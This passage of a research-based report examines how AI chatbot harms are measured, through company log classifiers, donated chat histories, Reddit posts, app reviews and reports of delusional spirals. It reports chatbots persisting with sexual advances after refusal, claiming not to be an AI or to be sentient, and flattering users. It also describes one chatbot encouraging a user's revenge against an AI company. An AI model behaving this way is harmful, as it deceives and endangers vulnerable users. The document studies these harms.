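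In ordinary use, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations. But in the trial, where people could not choose between voice and text, the text conversations were generally more emotional. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Without the trial, someone might have concluded from the logs that voice makes people more emotional.

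### Why rare events are hard to count

Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when it is used to detect something rare. Suppose that 0.15 percent of a million conversations, or 1,500, involve suicidal planning. A classifier that catches 90 percent of them will find 1,350 and miss 150. If it wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the other 998,500, that adds about 4,990 false alarms. In total it will flag about 6,340 conversations, or 0.63 percent, which is about four times the true share. Only about one in five of those flags will be correct.

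The result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms:

| Unaffected conversations wrongly flagged | All conversations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.13% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 0.63% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 0.23% | 57% |
| 0.01% | 0.14% | 93% |

A company that knows its error rates can correct the total:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of real cases caught − false alarm rate)

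With the numbers above, this gives the right answer of 0.15 percent. But if the company believes its false alarm rate is 0.4 percent when it is really 0.5 percent, the formula gives 0.26 percent. If it believes the rate is 0.6 percent, the formula gives 0.04 percent. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false alarm rate raises or lowers the estimate by about three quarters.

False alarms can also hide improvement. If a company halved the true share of these conversations, the flagged share would fall only from 0.63 to 0.57 percent, and the company might conclude that it had achieved very little.

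Long conversations make false alarms more likely, because the classifier can be wrong about each message. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of messages, and one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation, it will wrongly flag about 10 percent of ten-message conversations and 63 percent of hundred-message ones. Companion users, who tend to chat at length, would look more troubled than they are. When Phang and colleagues tested a correction for this in the trial data, the heaviest users' scores fell somewhat, but the overall pattern remained.

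### Which error rates the companies published

Readers can't judge a count of rare events without knowing how many real cases the classifier misses and how many unaffected conversations it flags, and neither company has published both figures.

| Analysis | Published check on the classifier | Real cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues, 2025 | Small internal set of examples, results not given | Not published | Not published |
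| Anthropic, 2025 | Agreement with people on 100 conversations | Not published | Not published |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | None for the estimates of users affected | Not published | Not published |
| Sharma and colleagues, 2026 | Agreement with one person on 50 conversations | About 12% at the first screening, not published for later stages | Not published |

OpenAI explains in a footnote that its system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. It does not say whether the 0.15 percent is the share its system flagged or an estimate corrected for errors. If it is the share flagged, the false alarm rate cannot be much above 0.15 percent, but most of the flags could still be wrong. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI also acknowledges the opposite error, saying that a classifier used to block harmful content sometimes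 underestimated how serious the content was.

Anthropic has disclosed more. Its *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that Claude agreed with human raters 84.3 percent of the time on the type of conversation and 93.9 percent of the time on whether the conversation was a request for content. That is reasonable for sorting conversations into broad types, but agreement means little for rare events, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 99.85 percent of conversations if only 0.15 percent were real cases.

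In the later study, Claude's severity ratings exactly matched one person's 74 percent of the time and were within one level 96 percent of the time. But calling a moderate case severe counts as being within one level, and such errors could inflate the 0.076 percent figure, which covers only severe cases. The researchers sensibly added extra severe cases to their test set, since 50 random conversations would probably have contained none. However, this set can't show how often the classifier raises false alarms in ordinary conversations.

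There is less evidence for the study's most serious finding, that some users seemed to have been misled or to have done something they regretted. The classifiers found signs in 0.048 percent of conversations that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 percent that they had acted in ways that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude wrote and regretting it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because many people would never return to tell Claude what happened.

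That would be right if false alarms were negligible, but the researchers checked these classifiers against only a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged far more conversations. This shows that false alarms are rare among all conversations, but they could still be common among the roughly 720 flagged for false beliefs. The group summaries describe specific actions, such as cancelling subscriptions and ending relationships, so it is unlikely that most of the flags were wrong. But the same model that flagged the conversations also wrote the descriptions behind those summaries.

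In the example above, reading 200 randomly chosen flagged conversations would be enough to estimate the share of correct flags to within about 6 percentage points. Estimating how many cases the classifier misses is much harder, because only 150 of the roughly 994,000 unflagged conversations are real cases. A person who read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations would have a 14 percent chance of finding even one. Reading conversations that the classifier almost flagged would be more efficient, but it would not find cases the classifier had missed completely.

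### What outsiders can check

Company analyses have advantages over surveys and interviews. They include people who would never join a study, examine what users typed, and can cover models still in use. Sharma and colleagues, for example, published their results the month after the conversations took place.

Both companies have also released many of the instructions they gave their classifiers. Outsiders can criticise the definitions and run the same classifiers on other conversations, but they can't rerun the analysis on the original ones. Even the MIT researchers, who helped design OpenAI's survey and trial, did not analyse ChatGPT's logs. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so those from December 2025 may be deleted before anyone gets permission to check them.

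The companies also decide what counts as a problem. OpenAI reported that an update to its default model had reduced undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent, but OpenAI itself defined "undesirable", with advice from clinicians. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI also used deliberately difficult test conversations, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on these do not represent ordinary use.

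It is harder to tell whether the companies publish selectively. Both have published results that look bad for them, which counts against the idea that they release only good news. Sharma and colleagues, for example, found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, and that such conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase could reflect changes in the models, in their users or in who gives feedback.

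But outsiders can't see which analyses the companies never ran or chose not to publish. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates, for example, do not separate heavy users from occasional ones, although its earlier research had found that emotional conversations were concentrated among a small number of people. The estimates also do not cover how users fared afterwards. Of the company studies described here, only the OpenAI and MIT research linked conversations to people's answers about their own lives, and it did so only for the trial participants and the few hundred survey respondents.

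The companies that specialise in companionship have disclosed much less. Neither Replika's maker nor Character.AI appears to have published a comparable analysis of its users' conversations. Fang and colleagues cite a figure of 20,000 queries a second for Character.AI, or about 1.7 billion a day, which measures the service's traffic but not its users' wellbeing. Character.AI has evidently assessed some of its users, since the Illinois Attorney General described risk scores in the company's records. Results from Claude and ChatGPT can't substitute for analyses of companion services. Anthropic warns that services built for role-play or companionship may see very different patterns, and says it trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play.

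In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would have access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. The assessors can publish their findings, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Neither company is known to have asked them to study users' conversations or check its mental health estimates. If OpenAI did, the assessors could test the classifier behind the 0.15 percent figure, starting with a few hundred of the conversations the classifier flagged.

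## What can be learned when users donate their conversations?

Outsiders can't rerun a provider's analysis, but users can give researchers their own copies of the same conversations, which is called data donation. This doesn't depend on the provider's goodwill, and because researchers are in contact with the donors, they can also ask them how they are doing. The drawback is that the sample includes only people who agree to hand over private chats, and most people who start such a study don't.

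### From recruitment to labelled chats

Many donation studies recruit through Prolific, a site that pays research participants, and screen for people who have used a particular chatbot for some time. A screening question about companionship would exclude people like Gareth, who don't think of their chatbot as a companion.

Participants then need a copy of their chats. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, wrote a Chrome extension that saved a participant's Character.AI conversations as a file on the participant's computer. This method is quick, but it excludes people who only use a phone or who don't trust an unfamiliar extension.

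Users can instead make a legal request for their data. Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. The UK has kept this right, so Gareth could use it. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) guided 300 ChatGPT users through such requests for *Bowling with ChatGPT*. The files gave the time of each message and the model that wrote each reply. Records from companion apps can be much less complete. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed chats from 130 Replika and Character.AI users for *From Reliance to Overreliance*, but only 63 users' chats had usable timestamps.

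Participants can usually redact the file before uploading it. Zhang and colleagues' tool let them do this on their own computers. Karnam and colleagues also left out the file containing each user's name, email address and phone number.

The researchers join each log to the same person's survey answers. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the survey first and requested the chats at the end, so they also have survey answers from 894 people who didn't donate. Karnam and colleagues gave their survey after the donation, so they can't use it to compare donors with people who refused.

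Finally, researchers have to label the chats. Zhang and colleagues had one language model summarise each session on their own server and another classify the summaries. Three people checked samples and agreed with the models on 97 percent of summaries and 93 percent of classifications. A model with high average agreement can still mislabel rare but important replies. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a model to label replies in which a chatbot disagreed with the user, set a limit or suggested outside help. The model found only about a third of the replies that human readers had put in this category.

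The table shows how many people remained at each stage of four donation studies. One of them, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), used donated ChatGPT histories to find out how often people have AI answer surveys for them.

| Study | Entered | Eligible | Donated chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,836 | 1,417, of whom 1,131 finished the survey | 237 (21% of those surveyed) |
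| *How AI Companionship Develops* | 320 | 303 | 167 (55%) |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 4,600 | 2,884 | 767 (27%) |
| Karnam and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | 300 |

Payment doesn't explain the differences in donation rates. Zhang and colleagues offered $20 for the chats and 21 percent donated, while *How AI Companionship Develops* offered $15 and 55 percent donated. But the second study admitted only people using a computer with a suitable browser, so its rate excludes some people who couldn't export their chats. Its 167 donors also include 37 who sent only screenshots, and without them the rate is 43 percent.

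Good tools don't guarantee donors either. For *Emotional Risks and Ethical Challenges in AI Companionship* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, the student built a browser extension and a website where people could edit or delete any message before donating their ChatGPT conversations. Nobody donated, so the student used a public collection of chats instead.

### Stated motives and actual conversations

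Zhang and colleagues' study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. The participants were US adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. The 237 donors in the final version contributed 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages, or about 2,000 messages per donor.

Of the 1,131 respondents, 11.8 percent chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0 percent used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words. The donated chats suggested even more companionship. According to the paper, 80.3 percent of sessions involved emotional and social support, 68.0 percent involved romantic role-play, and 30.7 percent involved role-play with dark or illicit themes.

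Some of this gap comes from asking people for their main reason for using Character.AI. Someone who uses it mostly for fun and occasionally for comfort would be right to choose entertainment, but their chats would still contain emotional support.

The 80.3 percent is also probably a share of donors who had at least one conversation of that kind, rather than a share of sessions. The preprint gives percentages for six topics to two decimal places, and each matches a whole number out of the 244 donors in that version. For example, 80.33 percent is 196 out of 244, and 68.03 percent is 166 out of 244. Six such matches would be very unlikely if the percentages were shares of 4,664 sessions. The average donor had about 20 sessions, so someone who sought comfort in only one of them could be counted in the 80.3 percent.

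Fiction also complicates the count. In one published example of emotional support, a user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy during a conflict, which sounds like a scene from a fantasy story. In another, a user talks about neglectful parents, which could easily be real. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companion-like talk may be part of a story rather than a continuing relationship.

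Two other figures in the paper are inconsistent. It reports that 92.9 percent of donors had at least one companionship conversation, but that only 47.8 percent of those with a different main reason did. About 13 percent of donors named companionship as their main reason, so even if all of them had such a conversation, the overall share could not be higher than about 54 percent. The 47.8 percent figure still supports the basic finding that many people who don't say they came for companionship have companion-like conversations.

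### Companionship and well-being

Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower than others (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70), on a scale where the average was about 4.8. The difference was larger among people who used the chatbots more intensively or were more willing to confide in them. Across all respondents, however, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being.

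The donated chats provided a check that did not rely on people's own accounts of their motives. In the preprint, donors whose sessions were more often about companionship also had lower well-being. The positive link between intensive use and well-being disappeared in this smaller group.

These findings don't show that companionship lowered anyone's well-being. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to name companionship as their main reason, so loneliness may have come first. The study also surveyed each person only once, so it could not detect a change in loneliness, although Diyi Yang, whose lab ran it, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI".

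The same group has since surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later. Those who were intensive users at the second survey had lower well-being than their starting scores would predict. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link between intensive use and lower well-being.

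This is better evidence than a single survey, but the order of events is still unclear. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up questionnaire. Someone who became depressed in the intervening year might have stopped seeing friends and then turned to a chatbot. Dated logs could help show which came first, but the follow-up relied on surveys alone.

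### How donors differ from other users

The preprint compares donors with people who answered the survey but kept their chats.

| | Donors | Non-donors |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 52.7% | 37.0% |
| Mainly use chatbots for entertainment | 65.8% | 30.3% |
| Mainly use chatbots for productivity | 13.5% | 47.7% |
| Mainly use chatbots for companionship | 12.7% | 11.6% |
| Average well-being | 4.36 | 4.90 |
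| Average intensity of use (standardised) | −0.25 | 0.07 |

Donors' well-being was 0.54 points lower, a slightly larger difference than the one between companionship users and everyone else. A researcher who studied only the donors would think Character.AI users were worse off than the full survey suggests.

The supplement to the journal article *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* compares people who donated their conversations with those who didn't, holding other traits constant. Single people had about 49 percent higher odds of donating. Longer-term users and people more willing to confide in chatbots were also more likely to donate. The odds of donating were about 17 percent lower for each extra point of well-being.

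The supplement's text describes donors as more intensive users, but its table shows that more intensive users were less likely to donate. The averages in the preprint support the table. Standardised scores average zero across the whole sample, which is possible here only if the −0.25 average belongs to the donors, the smaller group. So the table is almost certainly right, and the donated chats underrepresent the heaviest users, who matter most in a study of dependence.

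From the preprint's percentages, about 37 percent of people who mainly wanted entertainment donated, compared with 7 percent of those who mainly wanted productivity. Productivity is an unusual reason to use Character.AI, so a simpler explanation for part of this pattern may be that some of those respondents exaggerated their use to qualify for a paid survey and had few chats to donate.

#### How unequal donation distorts a rate

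Suppose 100 out of 1,000 users have suffered harm. If 30 percent of them donate their conversations and 20 percent of the other 900 do, researchers receive logs from 30 harmed users and 180 others. Harmed users then make up 30 of the 210 donors, or 14 percent, although they are only 10 percent of all users. Donated logs can also lead researchers to underestimate the rate of harm if shame makes harmed users less likely to donate.

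| Harmed users who donate | Other users who donate | All users who donate | Donors who are harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 21% | 14% |
| 21% | 21% | 21% | 10% |
| 10% | 22% | 21% | 5% |

The overall donation rate is 21 percent in every row, the same as in Zhang and colleagues' study. So researchers can't tell from that rate whether they are overestimating or underestimating the harm.

Sehgal and colleagues offer limited reassurance that people who share their data resemble those who don't. Months after 767 people had donated their ChatGPT histories, the researchers asked them for a second record, a list of the studies they had completed on Prolific. The 425 who agreed hardly differed from the 342 who didn't. The typical person in each group had about one ChatGPT conversation every four days, and the groups were similar in age, gender and country.

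But everyone in this comparison had already donated private chats once. It leaves out the 2,117 eligible people who hadn't, and they are the most likely to differ from the donors. A list of completed surveys is also much less revealing than a chat history, so people who worry about privacy had less reason to refuse.

### Can statistics correct for the missing donors?

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for unequal donation with a method named after the economist James Heckman. The method uses one equation to describe who donates and another to describe the outcome among donors:

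a person donates if a + b × Z + u > 0

donors' expected well-being = c + d × C + f × X + ρσλ

In the first equation, Z stands for measured traits such as age and relationship status, and u for everything unmeasured that affects the decision, such as how private someone is. In the second, C is the share of a donor's sessions that involve companionship, and X stands for other measured traits. The researchers want to know d, the link between companionship and well-being. The remaining letters stand for numbers that the method estimates from the data.

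The last term is the correction. ρ (rho) is the correlation between the unmeasured influences on donating and the unmeasured influences on well-being, and σ (sigma) is the typical size of the latter. λ (lambda) comes from the first equation and is larger for people who seemed unlikely to donate, because those who donate anyway probably had a strong unmeasured reason. If ρ is zero, those reasons are unrelated to well-being and the correction is zero.

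For example, about 27 percent of single people in the survey donated, compared with about 16 percent of people in relationships. This gives λ values of about 1.2 and 1.5. If ρ × σ were −0.3, selection would lower the average well-being of single donors by 0.36 points and that of donors in relationships by 0.45. Without the correction, people in relationships would look 0.09 points worse off, relative to single people, than they were.

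The method assumes that the unmeasured influences follow a bell curve. To work reliably, it also needs a variable that affects whether people donate but is not otherwise linked to their well-being. Without one, researchers can't easily separate a trait's effect on donating from its effect on well-being.

Zhang and colleagues had no such variable. They predicted donation from age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used chatbots, all of which also appear in their equation for well-being. This left the correction relying on the bell-curve assumption alone. Their first equation also left out willingness to confide and intensity of use, two of the strongest predictors of donation. In the preprint, one of the corrected models failed to produce a result. The corrected results from the chats therefore only weakly support the survey findings.

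Better study design could solve much of this problem. Researchers could measure everyone's well-being first, then offer a random half $10 for their chats and the other half $40. The larger payment would probably persuade more people to donate, but it would be unrelated to their measured well-being because researchers assigned it at random after the survey.

### What long histories can show

InVivoGPT, a collection by Karnam and colleagues, contains 138,231 ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Its 300 donors each contributed an average of 461 conversations spread over 714 days. They had written many of these before hearing of the study, which reduces the risk that they chatted differently because they knew researchers would be reading.

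The histories show that, over time, more participants treated ChatGPT as a companion and those conversations grew longer. ChatGPT also directed conversations more often. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of its suggestions about what to do or discuss next rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent. Few users could have reported this trend from memory, since most of Cheng and colleagues' 52 donors couldn't name their own most common type of request.

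The growth in companionship could mean that people became attached to ChatGPT, or it could come from the several changes OpenAI made to the model in those years. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to qualify, so the collection leaves out people who tried ChatGPT and soon gave up. The survey covered habits and demographics, not loneliness or mental health, so researchers can find worrying patterns in InVivoGPT but can't tell whether the users ended up worse off.

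Half the participants lived in the United States, which suggests that the approach can work outside Europe when a provider offers everyone the same export. But the export has to be usable, and when *How AI Companionship Develops* collected its data, Replika and Character.AI were the only companion platforms that supported exports.

### One set of chats, two reanalyses

Two teams have reanalysed the chats from *How AI Companionship Develops*. Chu and colleagues began with 553 donated transcripts and kept 145 after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. They kept 47 of the 57 Replika transcripts, but only 98 of the 496 from Character.AI.

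Removing fiction makes sense for a study of how chatbots respond to real distress. But some people may find it easier to express suicidal thoughts through a character than to admit them directly, and a reader could mistake their messages for fiction. Zhang and colleagues kept role-play in their analysis, so their results describe a different part of Character.AI than those of Chu and colleagues.

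In the remaining transcripts, Replika was about 22 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to respond to inner distress with a follow-up question. But the donated files don't include the settings that users or the platform had given each character. If a character replied coldly to someone in distress, the researchers couldn't tell whether its creator had designed it to be cold.

Nguyen and colleagues grouped and filtered the same donors' chats differently, leaving 114 transcripts from 110 people. They looked for 14 signs of emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of harm connected with the chatbot. At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2 percent of transcripts, and at least one harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5 percent).

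The first figure is less alarming than it sounds. The most widespread sign was treating the chatbot as a real companion, as when one user asked it for stories about its "life as a spy". Only 9.8 percent of users' messages contained any of the signs, and five transcripts accounted for 61 percent of those messages. OpenAI found a similar concentration in its research on heavy users.

The length of time the chats cover is also unclear. The original researchers reported that 139 of the 167 donors had shared chats spanning more than a month. But among the 63 people with usable timestamps, Nguyen and colleagues found a median span of 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours. At least 32 people therefore had a span that short, but by the original count only 28 donors shared chats spanning a month or less. The surviving timestamps may cover only part of each history. Until someone resolves the discrepancy,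 the collection is weak evidence about dependence that develops over weeks.

### What it means when a harm does not appear

Thirteen of the 35 harms on Nguyen and colleagues' list never appeared in the transcripts. This doesn't mean that they never happen. If a harm affects a share p of users, the chance that a random sample of n people contains no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing, which is approximately:

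highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, a harm that never appeared among 110 donors could still affect up to about 2.7 percent of users. With Zhang and colleagues' 237 donors, the limit would be about 1.3 percent. A harm could therefore affect about 150,000 of Character.AI's 12 million monthly users without appearing in a sample of that size.

Even this limit holds only if donors are a random sample and researchers recognise every case. If harmed users were half as likely to donate as others, the limit for 237 donors would rise to about 2.5 percent. If the labelling also missed half the cases, it would rise to about 5 percent.

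Donation studies would need to be far larger to rule out rare harms. To show that a harm affects fewer than one user in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 donors without a single case. At $20 per donor, the payments alone would cost $600,000. Researchers can learn more about harms that rare for the same money by looking for people who say they have been harmed and asking them for their logs.

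## What can be learned from people who come forward?

Some users come forward without being asked by a researcher. They post screenshots of their companions on Reddit, complain in app stores, write to support groups or hire a lawyer. Because they choose to speak, they may be even less typical than people who donate their chats for $20, but they can lead researchers to harms that a donation study would miss.

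### What users post in public

One of the largest collections of this kind comes from r/replika, the main Reddit community for Replika users. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues (a different Zhang from the one who led the Character.AI study) downloaded six years of posts, up to March 2023, and used software to read the text in the screenshots. This gave them 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users, along with the posts containing them.

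The researchers first tried to sort the excerpts using existing lists of AI harms, such as financial loss and loss of agency. These lists left out much of what was in the excerpts, so the researchers added behaviours from research on human relationships. They ended up with 13 kinds of harmful behaviour in six categories.

| Category | Share of harmful excerpts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Continuing sexual advances after the user refuses |
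| Breaking the rules of a relationship | 25.9% | Dismissing the user's feelings, or "cheating" on them |
| False information | 18.7% | Claiming not to be an AI |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Calling the user a failure |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Making drug use sound appealing |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Suggesting that it is secretly watching the user |

Zhang and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role by who started the harmful exchange and how directly the chatbot took part. A chatbot that insults a user unprompted is a perpetrator, and one that suggests taking drugs is an instigator. When the user starts the exchange, a chatbot that joins in is a facilitator, and one that encourages the user or fails to object is an enabler. In one excerpt, a user expressed suicidal thoughts and Replika replied with enthusiasm. That reply would have been harmless if the user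 had been describing a holiday plan, so a classifier that reads only the chatbot's messages would miss many enablers.

The researchers labelled 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts themselves and found harmful behaviour in 454, or 23 percent. They then used GPT-4o, a language model, to label the other 33,390. Their total was 10,371 harmful excerpts, which means the model flagged about 30 percent of the excerpts it labelled. Chance can't explain a gap that large. The model probably labelled excerpts as harmful more readily than the researchers did, and by their standard the total is likely to be at least a fifth too high.

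Even an accurate figure would not measure the share of Replika conversations that are harmful, because people post exchanges that are funny, touching or shocking. In one popular challenge, users gave Replika an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do. Most of the physical aggression also took place in role-play. Some users found the aggression upsetting, but others had set out to provoke it.

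App reviews are closer to ordinary complaints. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) draws on 154,315 English reviews of Replika from the Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. The researchers used software to pick out negative reviews, then a language model to flag complaints of sexual harassment among them. They read all 1,040 flagged reviews, rejected 240 and analysed the remaining 800.

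In 177 of these reviews, users complained that the chatbot persisted with sexual behaviour, often after they had told it to stop. In 93, users described romantic or sexual messages that led to a request to buy a subscription. One user had set the chatbot to act as a brother so that it wouldn't flirt, but it still flirted. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

The 800 reviews are about 0.5 percent of the total, but the researchers had discarded a third of all reviews for being very short or very long. They dropped the long ones to save money on labelling, and these may have included some of the most detailed complaints.

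The timing of the complaints is more informative than their total. Complaints rose sharply around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies. In December, when the company extended erotic selfies to male avatars, they peaked at just under 3 percent of that month's reviews. They fell after the company restricted erotic role-play in early 2023. This rise and fall followed changes to the product too closely to be explained by reviewers' general tendency to complain. Press coverage is also unlikely to have caused the rise, because most of it came after the peak.

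#### A community that likes its companions

Posts in another Reddit community, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, give a much happier impression. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 posts from the group, which had more than 27,000 members. A language model classified 25.4 percent of the posts as describing a clear net benefit to the user's life and 3.0 percent as describing a clear net harm. Most posts did not address the net effect, but more than four in five of those that did were positive.

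Some posts described problems but not a net harm. The model found emotional dependence in 9.5 percent of posts, confusion about reality in 4.6 percent and suicidal thoughts in 1.7 percent. When the researchers gave the same task to a second language model, its results agreed only moderately with the first model's, so these percentages are rough.

The researchers could get only the top-ranked posts from Reddit's data service, and these tend to be the ones other members liked. People who had a bad experience and left would seldom appear among them. The moderators also ban discussion of whether AI is conscious, because they think it derails the group. Researchers therefore can't use these posts to find out how many members believe their companion is conscious, a belief common among people who report serious harm.

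Harmful behaviour appeared in 23 percent of the hand-labelled Replika excerpts, and clear net harm in 3 percent of the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI posts. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first measures how often the chatbot's replies were harmful and the second measures how often users were worse off overall. The two communities also attract different kinds of posts.

### Nineteen people who shared their chats

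A screenshot shows a bad moment, but researchers need the whole conversation history to see what led to it, preferably from someone who knows that things went wrong. SPIRALS, a Stanford research group, asks on its website, "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" Visitors can describe what happened and, if they wish, share their transcripts.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers found participants through a survey, journalists who had covered such cases, and the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Only four participants gave demographic information: three men and one woman, all between 30 and 55. One of the 19 died by suicide.

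The histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 20,600 messages per person. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the average had 82. The shorter half of the conversations therefore held less than 9 percent of the messages, and most messages came from long conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced.

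Nine of the histories involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of AI sentience. Some participants designed rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot's memory and check that it was still the same one. One person started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a living version of one of the characters.

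#### Labelling the messages

The researchers wrote 28 codes, each a yes-or-no label for a single message, and had a language model apply them.

| Subject | Number of codes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6 | The chatbot calls the user's idea historic |
| Affection | 4 | The user expresses romantic interest |
| Delusion | 8 | The chatbot claims to be conscious |
| Suicide, self-harm and violence | 8 | The chatbot discourages violence |
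| The user's mental health | 2 | The user describes feeling alone |

More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and more than 45 percent of all messages showed signs of delusion. Both definitions are broad. The most common form of sycophancy, found in 36.3 percent of the chatbots' messages, was restating what the user had just said. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots often did this while telling users they were unique, but therapists and ordinary AI assistants also restate what people tell them. The delusion codes include treating the chatbot as a person, which many users of companion chatbots do. A narrower code for delusional thinking applied to 15.5 percent of users' messages.

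All 19 participants expressed friendship towards the chatbot and treated it as a person, and 15 expressed romantic interest. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely both to express romantic interest and to keep talking.

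The researchers found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed the user to help in 56.4 percent of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9 percent. Chatbots did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging it in 16.7 percent of cases and encouraging or facilitating it in 33.3 percent. One man, who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, threatened to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first, and encouraged him to take revenge if he still wanted to.

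Two researchers checked every message the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. They did not search all the other messages for cases the model had missed, so the true numbers could be higher.

Three people labelled each of 560 test messages. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For the codes in general, it was 0.61 among the human raters and 0.57 between the model and the human majority, which is moderate to fairly good. But for the code about chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, kappa between the model and the human majority was 0.08, hardly better than chance. The crisis messages, which people checked by hand, are therefore much stronger evidence than the model's count of chatbots that exaggerated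 what they could do.

### What users report, and what their families report

Interviews can cover what people did after closing the app, which logs don't show. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), from the same Stanford group, reports on interviews with nine people who said they had lost touch with reality after using general-purpose chatbots. Participants often began with practical or creative tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration. Some publicised the work they had done with the chatbot, contacted strangers about it or tried to patent it. They also described losing sleep and money and straining their relationships.

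The researchers' poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), calls for clearer terms than "delusion" and "psychosis" for such varied experiences. Like surveys, the interviews probably miss people who still believe their delusions.

Relatives may come forward on a user's behalf. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed reports sent to the Human Line Project through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and reports with too little detail, they had 95 from users and 90 from other people, mostly close relatives and partners. Clinicians then recorded what each report described.

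| Described in the report | Users' own reports | Reports by others |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Loss of insight (not recognising that one is ill) | 22% | 60% |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 17% | 46% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Compulsive chatbot use | 21% | 4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |
| Admission to hospital | 20% | 22% |

Relatives may notice that someone has stopped answering the phone but often can't see what the chatbot wrote, while users know what it wrote but may not recognise that they are ill. Morrin and colleagues suggest another explanation, that relatives may report more severe or more conspicuous cases, although the similar rates of hospital admission count somewhat against it. People other than the users also reported four deaths by suicide, which the users could not have reported themselves.

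Some gaps in the reports come from the questions people were asked. The form for relatives did not ask about earlier psychiatric diagnoses, so although only 32 percent of all 185 reports mentioned one, this does not show that most of these people had no history of mental illness. Among the users' own reports, 55 percent mentioned an earlier diagnosis.

Deciding who was deluded was also difficult. The paired clinicians agreed on only 71 percent of reports (kappa 0.52), partly because many accounts were short and didn't make clear how firmly the person held a belief. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as an early warning and say the reports can't show how common these harms are or whether chatbots caused them.

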